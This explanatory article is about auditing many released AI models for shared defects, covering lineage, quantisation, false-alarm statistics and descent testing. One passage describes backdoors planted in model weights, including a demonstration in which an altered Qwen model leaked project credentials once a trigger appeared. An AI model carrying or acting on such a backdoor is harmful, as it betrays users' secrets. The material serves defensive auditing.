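# Auditing many released AI models for defects they share

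## What is audited, and what counts as a shared defect

Developers release AI models as sets of files, many of them on model repositories, which are public sites where anyone can download them. Hugging Face, the best known, hosts more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Developers made most of these by taking an existing model, called a base model, and training it a little further on their own data, blending it with another model, or shrinking it to fit a smaller machine. The resulting models are the base model's descendants, and a defect in the base can appear in thousands of them even if their publishers did nothing wrong.

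Auditing for shared defects means examining many released models together, finding a defect they share, and working out where it entered so that people know what to repair. Help Net Security points out that without a record of a model's lineage (which model came from which), incident responders cannot tell whether a fault began in that model, in a parent or in later training.

### The parts of a released model

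An artefact is any file or set of files that makes up a released model. There are six kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by following a typed question through them.

First, the chat template, a text pattern, wraps the question in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The tokenizer then cuts the wrapped text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The rest of the process uses weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The US standards agency NIST, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Each token's number identifies a row in a table of weights, and that row, often a few thousand numbers long, represents the token in every later calculation.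 The model code uses the weights, often billions of them, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It reads its settings, such as the number of layers and the token that ends an answer, from a short text file called the configuration.

A released model may include an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies a base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, unchanged and adds two thin matrices, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns). The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so its publisher has to tell users which base it needs, while publishers of full weights don't have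 to.

### The steps of production and the flaws they introduce

A developer starts building a model by collecting text from the web, books and code, and filtering it. Questions from a public test can slip into this collection and inflate the finished model's score on that test. A base model trained on the contaminated collection has this flaw, and models derived from it usually do too. A second base model that another developer trained on the same collection would also have the flaw, even though the two base models share no weights.

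In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the model predicts the next token well. To save time, training code often packs several short documents into one sequence. If the code doesn't separate them, the model learns to treat unrelated texts as one. Every model built from these weights starts with that flaw.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. It often relies on human ratings, and raters who prefer agreeable answers can teach a model to agree with users who are mistaken. Developers often publish both the raw and post-trained versions, and only models built from the post-trained version inherit this flaw.

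Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, usually by someone other than the model's original developer. It can weaken the refusals a model learned in post-training. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance. A publisher who checks only task scores would miss the loss. The fine-tune shares this weakness with any model made from it, but not with other fine-tunes of the same base.

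Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. The parents may have used different chat templates, but the merged model ships with only one, so some of what it inherited from the other parent was trained with different markers. The merged model and its descendants share this mismatch, which neither parent has.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. In a common four-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one step size *s*, and each weight *w* is stored as the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, then *s* is 0.1 and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.05. A single outlier of 7.0 raises *s* to 1, and every weight in the group between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. The damage is confined to the compressed copy and anything made from it.

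Format conversion rewrites a model in the layout that another program requires. It should change nothing else, but a conversion script can drop a setting, such as the one that specifies which token ends an answer, and the converted model then keeps generating text after its answer is complete. Other models converted with the same version of the script may have the same defect, whoever trained them.

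### Generation defects and shared defects

A generation defect is a flaw that entered an artefact while someone was making it, through its data, training run, code, tokenizer or conversion. The definition excludes deployment faults. The Entrepreneur article notes that inference software, prompts and generation settings can all change the results from the same weights, so an operator who sets these badly will get poor answers from a sound artefact. Quantisation can cause either kind of fault. A published quantised copy is an artefact and can have a generation defect, but if a server rounds the weights as it loads them, any fault this causes is a deployment fault.

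A shared defect is a generation defect that appears in two or more artefacts because of a common cause. If two developers write their own conversion scripts and each forgets the token that ends an answer, their models fail in the same way by coincidence, and correcting one script does not help users of the other. If both developers had used the same faulty script, a single correction made in time would have prevented both failures. Whether such a correction would have prevented the defect in every affected artefact is a fair working test of a common cause. The cause can be a common ancestor, but it can also be a data set, a tokenizer or a tool.

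Most generation defects are accidents, but some are deliberate. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code, and describes poisoning, in which an attacker trains hidden behaviour into the weights. This behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The security firm ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored model to show how easily this can be done. According to Help Net Security, the firm used a public data set and a rented graphics processor to alter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool, it disclosed a project's credentials once the trigger appeared.

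The definition covers both planted and accidental flaws because both can pass to descendant models by the same routes. Ordinary use is less likely to expose a planted flaw than an accidental one, because an attacker picks a trigger that nobody is likely to type by chance. Researchers therefore build separate detectors for these backdoors.

### One invented family

Alder is a hypothetical base model. A law firm fine-tunes it on contracts and publishes Alder-Law. A hospital fine-tunes it on medical texts and publishes Alder-Clinic. A hobbyist averages the weights of these two models to make Alder-Duo, and someone else compresses that into Alder-Duo-4bit. Three defects arise as these models are made.

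The tokenizer flaw is the oldest. Alder's developer built the vocabulary from a sample of text that included server logs, and one long serial string occurred so often that it received its own entry. The developer then removed the logs before pretraining. The string is now an under-trained token, an entry in the vocabulary that hardly ever appeared in the training data, and its row in the table of weights, *e*, is still close to its random starting values. Neither fine-tune uses the string. If a model keeps separate tables for input and output, training doesn't change the input row of a token that never occurs, so *e* is the same in both fine-tunes (leaving aside training methods that shrink all weights a little at every step). Averaging the two with shares *λ* and 1 − *λ* therefore gives *λe* + (1 − *λ*)*e* = *e*. Compression rounds *e* only slightly, so all five models have the flaw.

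The data flaw came from a script that dropped decimal points when it extracted tables from web pages, so a dose of 0.5 mg became 05 mg and then 5 mg. Alder learned many wrong doses from these tables. Alder-Law inherits them because its training on contracts did not correct them. Alder-Clinic trained on correct pharmacy texts, which fixed most of them. The effect on Alder-Duo, which merges the two, is harder to predict. If *w* stands for Alder's weights, and *L* and *C* for the changes made by the law firm and the hospital, an equal average gives *w* + ½*L* + ½*C*, which contains half of the hospital's correction. Half the correction need not mean half as many wrong doses, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, so an auditor has to test Alder-Duo with questions about doses.

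The conversion flaw is the most recent. The tool that wrote Alder-Duo-4bit dropped the token that ends an answer. No other member of the family has this flaw, but the same version of the tool also processed a compressed copy of Birch, a model with different weights, data and tokenizer.

| Artefact | Tokenizer flaw | Data flaw | Conversion flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (base model) | Yes | Yes | No |
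| Alder-Law (fine-tune) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alder-Clinic (fine-tune) | Yes | Mostly corrected | No |
| Alder-Duo (merge) | Yes | Unknown until tested | No |
| Alder-Duo-4bit (compressed copy) | Yes | Probably as in the merge | Yes |
| Birch-4bit (unrelated) | No | No | Yes |

Real families are harder to define, because one brand name can cover several lineages. Cisco, the network-equipment company, notes that some of the chip-maker NVIDIA's Nemotron models use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others use weights from NVIDIA itself or from Meta's Llama. There is also no agreement on what counts as descent. Cisco observes elsewhere that one reviewer may call two models related and another may call them independent, each with a defensible argument. The narrow definition counts a model as a descendant only if it was made from another model's weights. This at least matches how Alder's wrong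 doses spread, but it would miss a model that had only trained on Alder's answers.

### Open weights, closed weights and in-house models

An auditor can examine only what the developer releases. Anyone can download, inspect, change and run the weights of an open-weight model. But F5 Labs researchers, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, point out that in most cases the developer does not disclose the training data and nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process. An auditor could find Alder's odd row in the weights but would not have the server logs needed to explain it.

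The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an online service. Outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. The provider usually controls when the model is updated, so a test result may describe a version no longer in service. A company uses an in-house model only for its own work, and outsiders cannot query it and may not know it exists.

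A defect in an open base model can pass into a closed product whose files only its owner can inspect. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes how a company could customise an open base model into a closed consumer product. Help Net Security reports an actual case, in which the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese startup. The digital ministers of the G7 countries similarly rejected a two-way division into open and closed in a framework they published in June 2026, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports.

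### Which file it is, and how it behaves

With open weights, an auditor can at least establish exactly which file is being audited by computing its cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code under a sound method such as SHA-256. A digital signature identifies the publisher, who signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this publisher signed these files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a way to build trust between model producers and users.

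NVIDIA lists every file of a model with its hash and puts one signature over the whole bundle, so that weights, configuration and tokenizer pass or fail verification together. Because it signs just before publication, the signature protects users against later changes, but not against defects introduced during data collection, training or conversion, which are already in the files. If every publisher in the Alder family signed its model correctly, all the signatures would verify, but Alder-Law would still give the wrong dose.

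Scovetta (2026) announced the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. As quoted by Help Net Security, the guidance advises readers to "establish provenance before behavior", because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." In an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Comparing the edited model's hash with the original's would expose the change immediately, while ordinary questions might never trigger the backdoor. But the comparison is only useful if the original is trustworthy. If the publisher planted the backdoor or introduced a defect by mistake, the hash will match even though the model is defective.

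A signature also doesn't establish a model's ancestry. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) notes that a publisher's identity shows who released an artefact, but not necessarily everything that went into it. Hashes help a little, since two repositories whose tokenizer files have the same hash hold the same tokenizer. But different hashes don't prove that two models' weights differ, because saving identical weights in a different order, or splitting them across more files, changes every hash.

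So the guidance starts with identity. It tells organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, and to keep watching for new variants and newly reported vulnerabilities after deployment. It classifies behaviour separately, in five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias) divided into 30 types of risk. NVIDIA followed this on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the tools combine shared risk definitions with evaluations and corrective training. The five categories group problems by the harm they do. An auditor of shared defects also needs to group them by cause, because Alder's wrong doses and a wrong dose from an unrelated model would fall in the same category but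 need different repairs.

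## What a comparison of many models can establish

Some defects show up only when an auditor compares many artefacts. In the best-documented case, researchers collected millions of cryptographic keys from the internet and broke thousands of them by comparing them with one another. Auditors of AI models seldom have a test as exact as this, so they have to deal with false alarms, related samples and chance patterns.

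### Keys that shared a prime

RSA, a widely used encryption method, gives each device a public key containing a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor *N* into its primes can calculate the private key. In 2012 nobody was publicly known to have factored *N* for a well-made 1,024-bit key, so each key looked sound when examined alone. But a computer can find the greatest common divisor of two such numbers in microseconds, even if nobody can factor either one.

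If two keys are 187 and 221, subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves 34. Dividing 187 by 34 leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 divides 34 exactly, so the greatest common divisor is 17. Dividing each key by 17 gives 187 = 11 × 17 and 221 = 13 × 17, which breaks both keys. With a working random number generator, two devices would practically never pick the same large prime, so a common factor is close to proof that something went wrong when the keys were made.

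In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues pooled 11,170,883 distinct values of *N*, most of them from their own scans of the public internet. Comparing every pair would have taken 30 years, so they instead multiplied all the numbers together and found the greatest common divisor of each number with the product of the rest, which took 5.5 hours on one processor core. They found 2,314 primes that divided 16,717 distinct keys. This gave them the private keys of 64,081 hosts, or 0.50% of the hosts in their scan that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections.

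They then looked for the cause. Devices from 41 manufacturers made up 99% of the hosts with breakable keys. Most were routers, firewalls and similar equipment that creates its keys automatically, often when first switched on, when it may have gathered almost no randomness. The researchers started a Linux machine 1,000 times under simulated versions of these conditions, and its random number generator was entirely predictable at the point where a server would normally request a key. Two devices in the same state generate the same first prime, but their second primes can differ if the clock advances to the next second while they are generating them. The researchers reproduced this with OpenSSL, a common encryption library, by controlling its inputs while it generated 14 million keys.

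In the same scan, 61% of TLS hosts used the same key as another host, but only 5.57% did so in a way the researchers considered vulnerable. Many of the others belonged to hosting companies or to a single organisation that used one key on many machines. AI models also share weights and tokenizers for ordinary reasons, so an auditor who finds a shared part still has to show that it is faulty.

A shared symptom can also have separate causes. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security firm and the badkeys project searched a large pool of keys for unusual runs of zeros and found two patterns. They traced one to CompleteFTP, a file transfer program whose code filled only 8 of every 32 bits with random data. The other, which appeared in certificates issued to Yahoo and Verizon among others, remains unexplained. Trail of Bits concluded that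 independent programs had failed in similar ways.

Correcting a tool does not repair what it has already produced. After CompleteFTP's developer replaced the faulty RSA code in 2019, the number of hosts with vulnerable keys stopped growing, but many customers updated the software and kept their old keys. Copies of a model that a faulty conversion script had already written would likewise remain after the script was fixed. Hastings, Fried and Heninger found in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (2016) that the number of hosts with keys broken by shared primes had even risen in the years after the flaw was disclosed in 2012.

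A program can check directly whether a configuration file is missing a setting, but few model defects can be settled this way. For most defects, a detector produces a score, sound models sometimes score high, and the auditor has to choose a cut-off.

### Rare defects and false alarms

Suppose a repository holds 2 million models and 1 in 10,000 has a certain defect. A detector flags 95% of the defective models (its sensitivity) and 1% of the sound ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 190 of the 200 defective models, but also 19,998 of the 1,999,800 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of the models it flags have the defect.

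In general, if *π* is the share of models with the defect, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate *f* has to be about as small as *sπ*, here a little under 1 in 10,000. Such a low rate would be hard to verify, because an auditor would need to run the detector on about 30,000 models known to be sound, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

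A second test is usually more practical. Suppose it costs too much to run on every model but has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The auditor runs it on the 20,188 models that the first test flagged. It correctly flags 171 of the 190 defective models and wrongly flags about 20 of the others, so about nine in ten of the models it flags are defective. Together, the two tests miss 29 of the 200 defective models, ten at the first stage and 19 at the second.

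| Procedure | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test on all models | 190 | 19,998 | 0.9% |
| Second test on all models | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |
| Second test on flagged models, unrelated errors | 171 | 20 | 90% |
| Second test on flagged models, related errors | 171 | 2,000 | 8% |

The last row assumes that the second test wrongly confirms one in ten of the first test's false alarms. This could happen if both tests react to the same harmless oddity, such as the unusual weights of a model trained on a rare language. The gain therefore depends on the second test using different evidence. If the first test inspects weights, the second could examine outputs.

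Related models can also share false alarms. If a harmless peculiarity of the base model Alder triggers the detector, it may do so in thousands of models derived from Alder. The number of these alarms is not evidence of a defect, and the auditor can often resolve them all by examining Alder itself.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, though real defects can be this rare. *Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (2017) cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues that found 184 vulnerable keys among more than two million in Taiwan's national digital certificate system, or about 1 in 11,000. Other defects are much rarer. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a large test of cryptography on Android devices, found 94 weak keys among 505 million RSA keys, or about 1 in 5 million. At that rate, a repository of 2 million models would probably contain no defective models, but the first detector would still flag about 20,000.

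### What a clean sample shows

An auditor who tests 300 independently drawn models and finds no defect can say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of all models have the defect, though some untested models may still have it. If a share *p* of all models has the defect, the chance that all 300 draws miss it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. For *n* draws the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

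The word "independent" describes how the auditor picked the models. If the auditor drew each one at random from a repository's complete list, the 1% bound holds for the models on that list, even if many of them are related. But auditors often start with a few well-known base models and collect descendants of each. Suppose the 300 models descend from six bases, and the base alone determines whether a model has the defect, as with Alder's under-trained token. Testing 50 descendants of one base then gives the same result 50 times, so the auditor has in effect tested only six bases. Even if those six were drawn at random from all bases, the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), meaning up to 39% of bases could have the defect.

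Most defects fall between these extremes, because later training corrects some of them. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the related ones. For *n* models in families of equal size it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of models per family and *r* is the correlation within a family. If *r* is 0, knowing that one member has the defect says nothing about the others. If *r* is 1, either all members have it or none do. The factor *m* − 1 appears because each model partly repeats the information from the *m* − 1 others in its family. For 300 models in six families of 50, the formula gives these results:

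| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the defect rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The two middle bounds are approximate because the formula is meant for the precision of an average, not for a count of zero. Even so, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by five-sixths.

The auditor can't estimate *r* from a sample without defects, because such a sample doesn't show whether defects cluster. The estimate has to come from how the defect arises, or from similar defects. The right grouping also depends on the cause. For a tokenizer flaw, a family is the set of models with the same tokenizer. For a conversion flaw, it is the set of files written by the same version of a tool, so Alder-Duo-4bit belongs with Birch-4bit and not with Alder-Law. The same 300 files could count as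 six for one defect and as 40 for another. All this assumes that the auditor can find out which model came from which, and publishers' records are often incomplete.

### Drawing files or drawing downloads

The share of models that are defective can be measured over all the files in a repository or over only the files people download. The two results can differ greatly because downloads are concentrated in a small fraction of models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of its models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The concentration persisted as the site grew. According to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year analysis, 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

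If an auditor draws 300 files at random with equal probability, there is only about a 3% chance of including any of the 200 most downloaded models, which account for half of all downloads. From a clean result, the auditor would learn a good deal about the many files that hardly anyone uses and very little about those 200. If the auditor instead gives each model a chance proportional to its downloads, about 149 of the 300 draws fall on the top 200, with some models drawn more than once. A clean result then means that at most about 1% of downloads deliver a defective file. The auditor would still learn little about obscure models, where a careless converter or an attacker might go unnoticed. With enough money, the auditor can test all 200 and draw a random sample from the rest.

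An auditor could set these chances using the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) published in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because Hugging Face counts every request for certain files, by default the configuration file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. An automatic process that requests this file every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. Hugging Face provides the detailed logs that could separate these cases only to the organisation that published the model, and only on a paid plan, according to its *Hub documentation*.

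Where an auditor draws a sample can matter more than its size. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* found that 1 in 172 of 75 million certificates collected from the internet had a key that shared a prime with another. In a sample of 100 million from Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of certificates issued by recognised authorities, only five did. The researchers attributed this gap, a factor of more than 100,000, overwhelmingly to small internet-connected devices. SandboxAQ's *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* reported no weak keys among millions from recent logs, but found five users of code-hosting sites whose keys came from a bug corrected in 2008. Finding no defects in a sample of models from large developers would be just as poor a guide to copies uploaded by hobbyists.

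### Positive controls

All the bounds above assume that the detector never misses a defect. If it finds only one defective model in five, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a defect rate as high as 5%, rather than 1%. The auditor can check the detector with a positive control, which means inserting a known fault into the artefact being audited and seeing whether the test detects it.

A test for under-trained tokens that looks for rows in the table of weights still close to their random starting values may work well on Alder but fail on Alder-Duo-4bit, where rounding has changed every row. To check, the auditor takes a copy of the merged model before compression and replaces an ordinary token's row with random values like those of an untrained token. The auditor then compresses the copy with the same tool and runs the test. If the test finds the altered row, its clean result on the published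 file is some evidence that the file has no under-trained tokens, but if it misses the row, the clean result is not evidence of this.

Detecting one planted fault isn't enough to estimate the test's sensitivity. If the test finds 20 planted faults out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such faults, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. Dividing the earlier 1% bound by 0.86 raises it to about 1.2%. The bound rises further if there are fewer planted faults or the test misses some of them.

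The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Finding an obvious planted fault shows only that the test can find obvious faults. Backdoors are especially difficult because the auditor has to choose a trigger without knowing what an attacker would choose. To estimate how many models in a repository are faulty, the auditor also needs to measure false alarms by testing models known to be sound.

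### Testing many patterns at once

After finding some defective models, an auditor usually looks for what they have in common, such as a base, a data set, a compression method or a version of some tool. With enough candidates, one will probably seem to fit by chance. If 41 independent properties have nothing to do with the defect and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 88%.

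*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers checked whether its errors on LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents, correlated with any of 34 properties of the questions. One correlation looked convincing. The model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions with a high density of entity phrases than on the rest, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. After a standard correction for testing 34 properties, that figure rose to 28%. On questions the researchers had set aside, the gap shrank to 5 points.

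The JANUS procedure guards against such mistakes in two stages. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors and divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the auditor calculates the difference in error rate between discovery questions that have it and those that don't. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions, keeping the number of each the same, and repeats the calculation. Any link between these shuffled properties, called decoys, and the errors is accidental.

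The decoys set the threshold for taking a real property seriously. If there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and *R* of the real ones and *D* of the decoys exceed a threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is

(*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*.

Suppose JANUS tests 10 properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and four decoys exceed the threshold. By chance alone, about 10 × 4/200 = 0.2 of the real properties would exceed it, so the estimated false share is 0.2/6, or 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then confirms a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

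As a positive control, the researchers wrote 160 questions about linked tables and made some deliberately harder. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when finding the answer from a project's name took three look-ups, compared with 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which were overlapping versions of the first. It confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks.

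JANUS's failure to confirm a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because its method made real differences hard to confirm. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points, depending on the benchmark's size and the number of properties, for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

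JANUS also raised more false alarms than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard correction mentioned above. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and applies a stricter limit when there are more candidates. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut JANUS's rate to about 4%. On this evidence, an auditor who can use the standard method has no reason to prefer decoys.

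Either method needs care when the items are models instead of questions. Shuffling labels one by one assumes that the items are interchangeable, but models from the same base are clustered, and the researchers did not test JANUS on clustered data. If the base determines both the defect and the property under suspicion, the auditor has to shuffle labels between whole families of models that share a base. With six families, three of which have the property, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. One matches the defect perfectly and another is its exact opposite, so a result this extreme has a 10% probability of arising by chance. Testing more descendants of the same bases doesn't lower that probability, but adding families does. With twelve families, six of which have the property, there are 924 ways to assign the labels, and the probability falls to 0.2%.

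## Tracing descent and counting copies in use

An auditor who knows which models descend from which can test base models first, check related models for any defect they find, and avoid counting one inherited flaw many times. Without a record of descent, an auditor might report Alder's tokenizer flaw as five separate defects, although the five cases amount to one independent observation.

### What publishers declare

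Each model on Hugging Face has a card, a page where the publisher can name the base model and say whether the new one is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the cards of all 1,817,398 public models on 25 June 2025. Only 31% of the models had a declared link to another model, as parent or child, but these accounted for 88% of downloads. Of the 540,838 models that named a parent, 79% were fine-tunes or adapters, 19% were quantised copies and 2% were merges.

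The links formed 25,184 families. Four in five had five or fewer members, while 117 had more than 1,000. The largest, with 32,554 members, descended from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. The ten largest held 173,593 models, almost a third of all linked models, so an auditor could examine the starting points of all these models by examining ten base models. Chen and colleagues also divided each line of descent into thirds. Models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 in the last third.

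The longest line of descent ran 40 steps, from Cohere's Command R to what appears from its name to be a single-layer version. One merged model had 65 declared parents.

Model cards often omit which models a model was derived from, so Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to record this for 2,875 heavily downloaded models. For some analyses, they credited each download of a descendant to its base model. This count is more useful for estimating how far a flaw in the base model has spread, because someone who downloads Alder-Law also receives Alder's wrong doses.

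They also found that organisations that compress or repackage other developers' models had become far more popular. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one such publisher, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%. A faulty conversion script at a publisher like this could damage models built on many unrelated bases, and a family tree of base models would not show the connection. Shared training data is also getting harder to trace. Models that disclosed their training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

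### Missing and wrong parents

To check the declarations, Chen and colleagues sampled 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models and looked up their origins in the developers' own documentation. Of the 177 models that named a parent, 172 (97.2%) named the right one. Of the 201 that named none, 79 (about two in five) had one. The model cards therefore gave the correct parent for 172 of 251 descendants, or 68.5%. A declared parent is good evidence of descent, but a blank field is almost no evidence that a model has no parent.

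These gaps compound over several generations. If every link had a 68.5% chance of appearing on a card, independently of the others, the cards would show the full path for only about 32% of a base model's great-grandchildren. The sample covered only popular models, and publishers of obscure ones may document them less carefully.

Some of the errors arose because the card had no option for format conversion. One publisher, for example, had listed a converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B as a fine-tune. An auditor tracing a conversion flaw like the one in Alder-Duo-4bit needs to know which models were converted.

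Records also disappear. Over 17 weeks in 2025, publishers deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 descendants a week untraceable. Other publishers changed their models without saying so. Chen and colleagues found substantive changes after release in 145,445 repositories, but only 1,899 used the card's field for pointing to a newer version. A card can therefore list the right parent without showing whether the descendant came from the version before or after a repair.

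### Testing for descent from outputs

When a model's card doesn't say which model it was derived from, an auditor can look for signs of descent in the model itself. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) does this with only black-box access.

To test whether a model *g* descends from a suspected parent *f*, the auditor sends both models the same short random prompts and compares the first token of each answer. The prompts exclude any whose next word is easy to guess. The similarity *μ* is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match. Any two language models agree some of the time, so the auditor also measures how often *g* agrees with control models, which resemble *f* in purpose but are not ancestors of *g*. The auditor infers descent only if *g* agrees with *f* significantly more often than with every control.

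Each comparison with a control gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if *g* were no closer to *f* than to that control. To allow for the number of comparisons, the auditor ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and requires the *k*-th to be at most 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1). With ten controls, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest and 0.05 for the largest. If there are several suspected parents, the auditor takes the one most similar to *g* and tests it against the other candidates and all the controls.

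Suppose Alder-Law agrees with Alder on 33% of prompts and with the nearest control on 30%. With 1,000 prompts the *p*-value is about 0.07, and the test finds no descent. With 3,000 prompts the same gap gives about 0.006, which passes. But a gap this small could also arise because two independent developers trained on similar text. More prompts therefore find more true descendants and also produce more false matches, as the results on two benchmarks show:

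| Benchmark | Prompts | Share of reported parents that were right | Share of descendants matched to their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BENCH-A | 500 | 100% | 81% |
| BENCH-A | 1,000 | 99% | 86% |
| BENCH-A | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| BENCH-B | 500 | 95% | 56% |
| BENCH-B | 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| BENCH-B | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

BENCH-A consists of 10 general-purpose base models and their descendants, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. Nikolić and colleagues checked its family links partly by hand. BENCH-B has 531 smaller models, including 57 bases, some of them specialised, and its links were compiled automatically. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 89% of descendants on BENCH-A and 82% on BENCH-B. It could not have done much better, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases on BENCH-A and 89% on BENCH-B.

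The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the parents it reported on BENCH-A were right, and fewer than 10% on BENCH-B. Two unrelated coding models may agree often simply because both write code, and a test without coding models among its controls will wrongly count that agreement as evidence of descent.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran the same test on 176 other language models. The test found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, an auditor who compared Alder with each of the 1.25 million Hugging Face models that have no declared link would get about 520 false matches, which would far outnumber the real descendants in a small family. The rate is based on a single error, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

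### Finding the direction of descent from weights

Two models are equally similar whichever came first, so the output test cannot show which is the parent. The auditor needs to know this because a flaw introduced in Alder-Clinic's training cannot have reached its parent, Alder.

An auditor with access to the weights can start by measuring the distance between two models, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. MoTHer, a method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, links models that are close together. It decides the direction of each link by comparing the models' kurtosis, a measure of how prominent extreme values are among the weights, on the assumption that kurtosis changes steadily in one direction along a line of descent. An algorithm then finds the directed tree that best fits the distances and directions.

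Distance between weights seems to be a more reliable part of MoTHer than kurtosis. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) used these distances to recover every link in 25 small family trees built for the study, though not the direction of the links. When Li and colleagues tested kurtosis as a rival to their own method, it got the direction right for 74.4% of parent–child pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and MoTHer as a whole found the base model in only 3 of 16 families.

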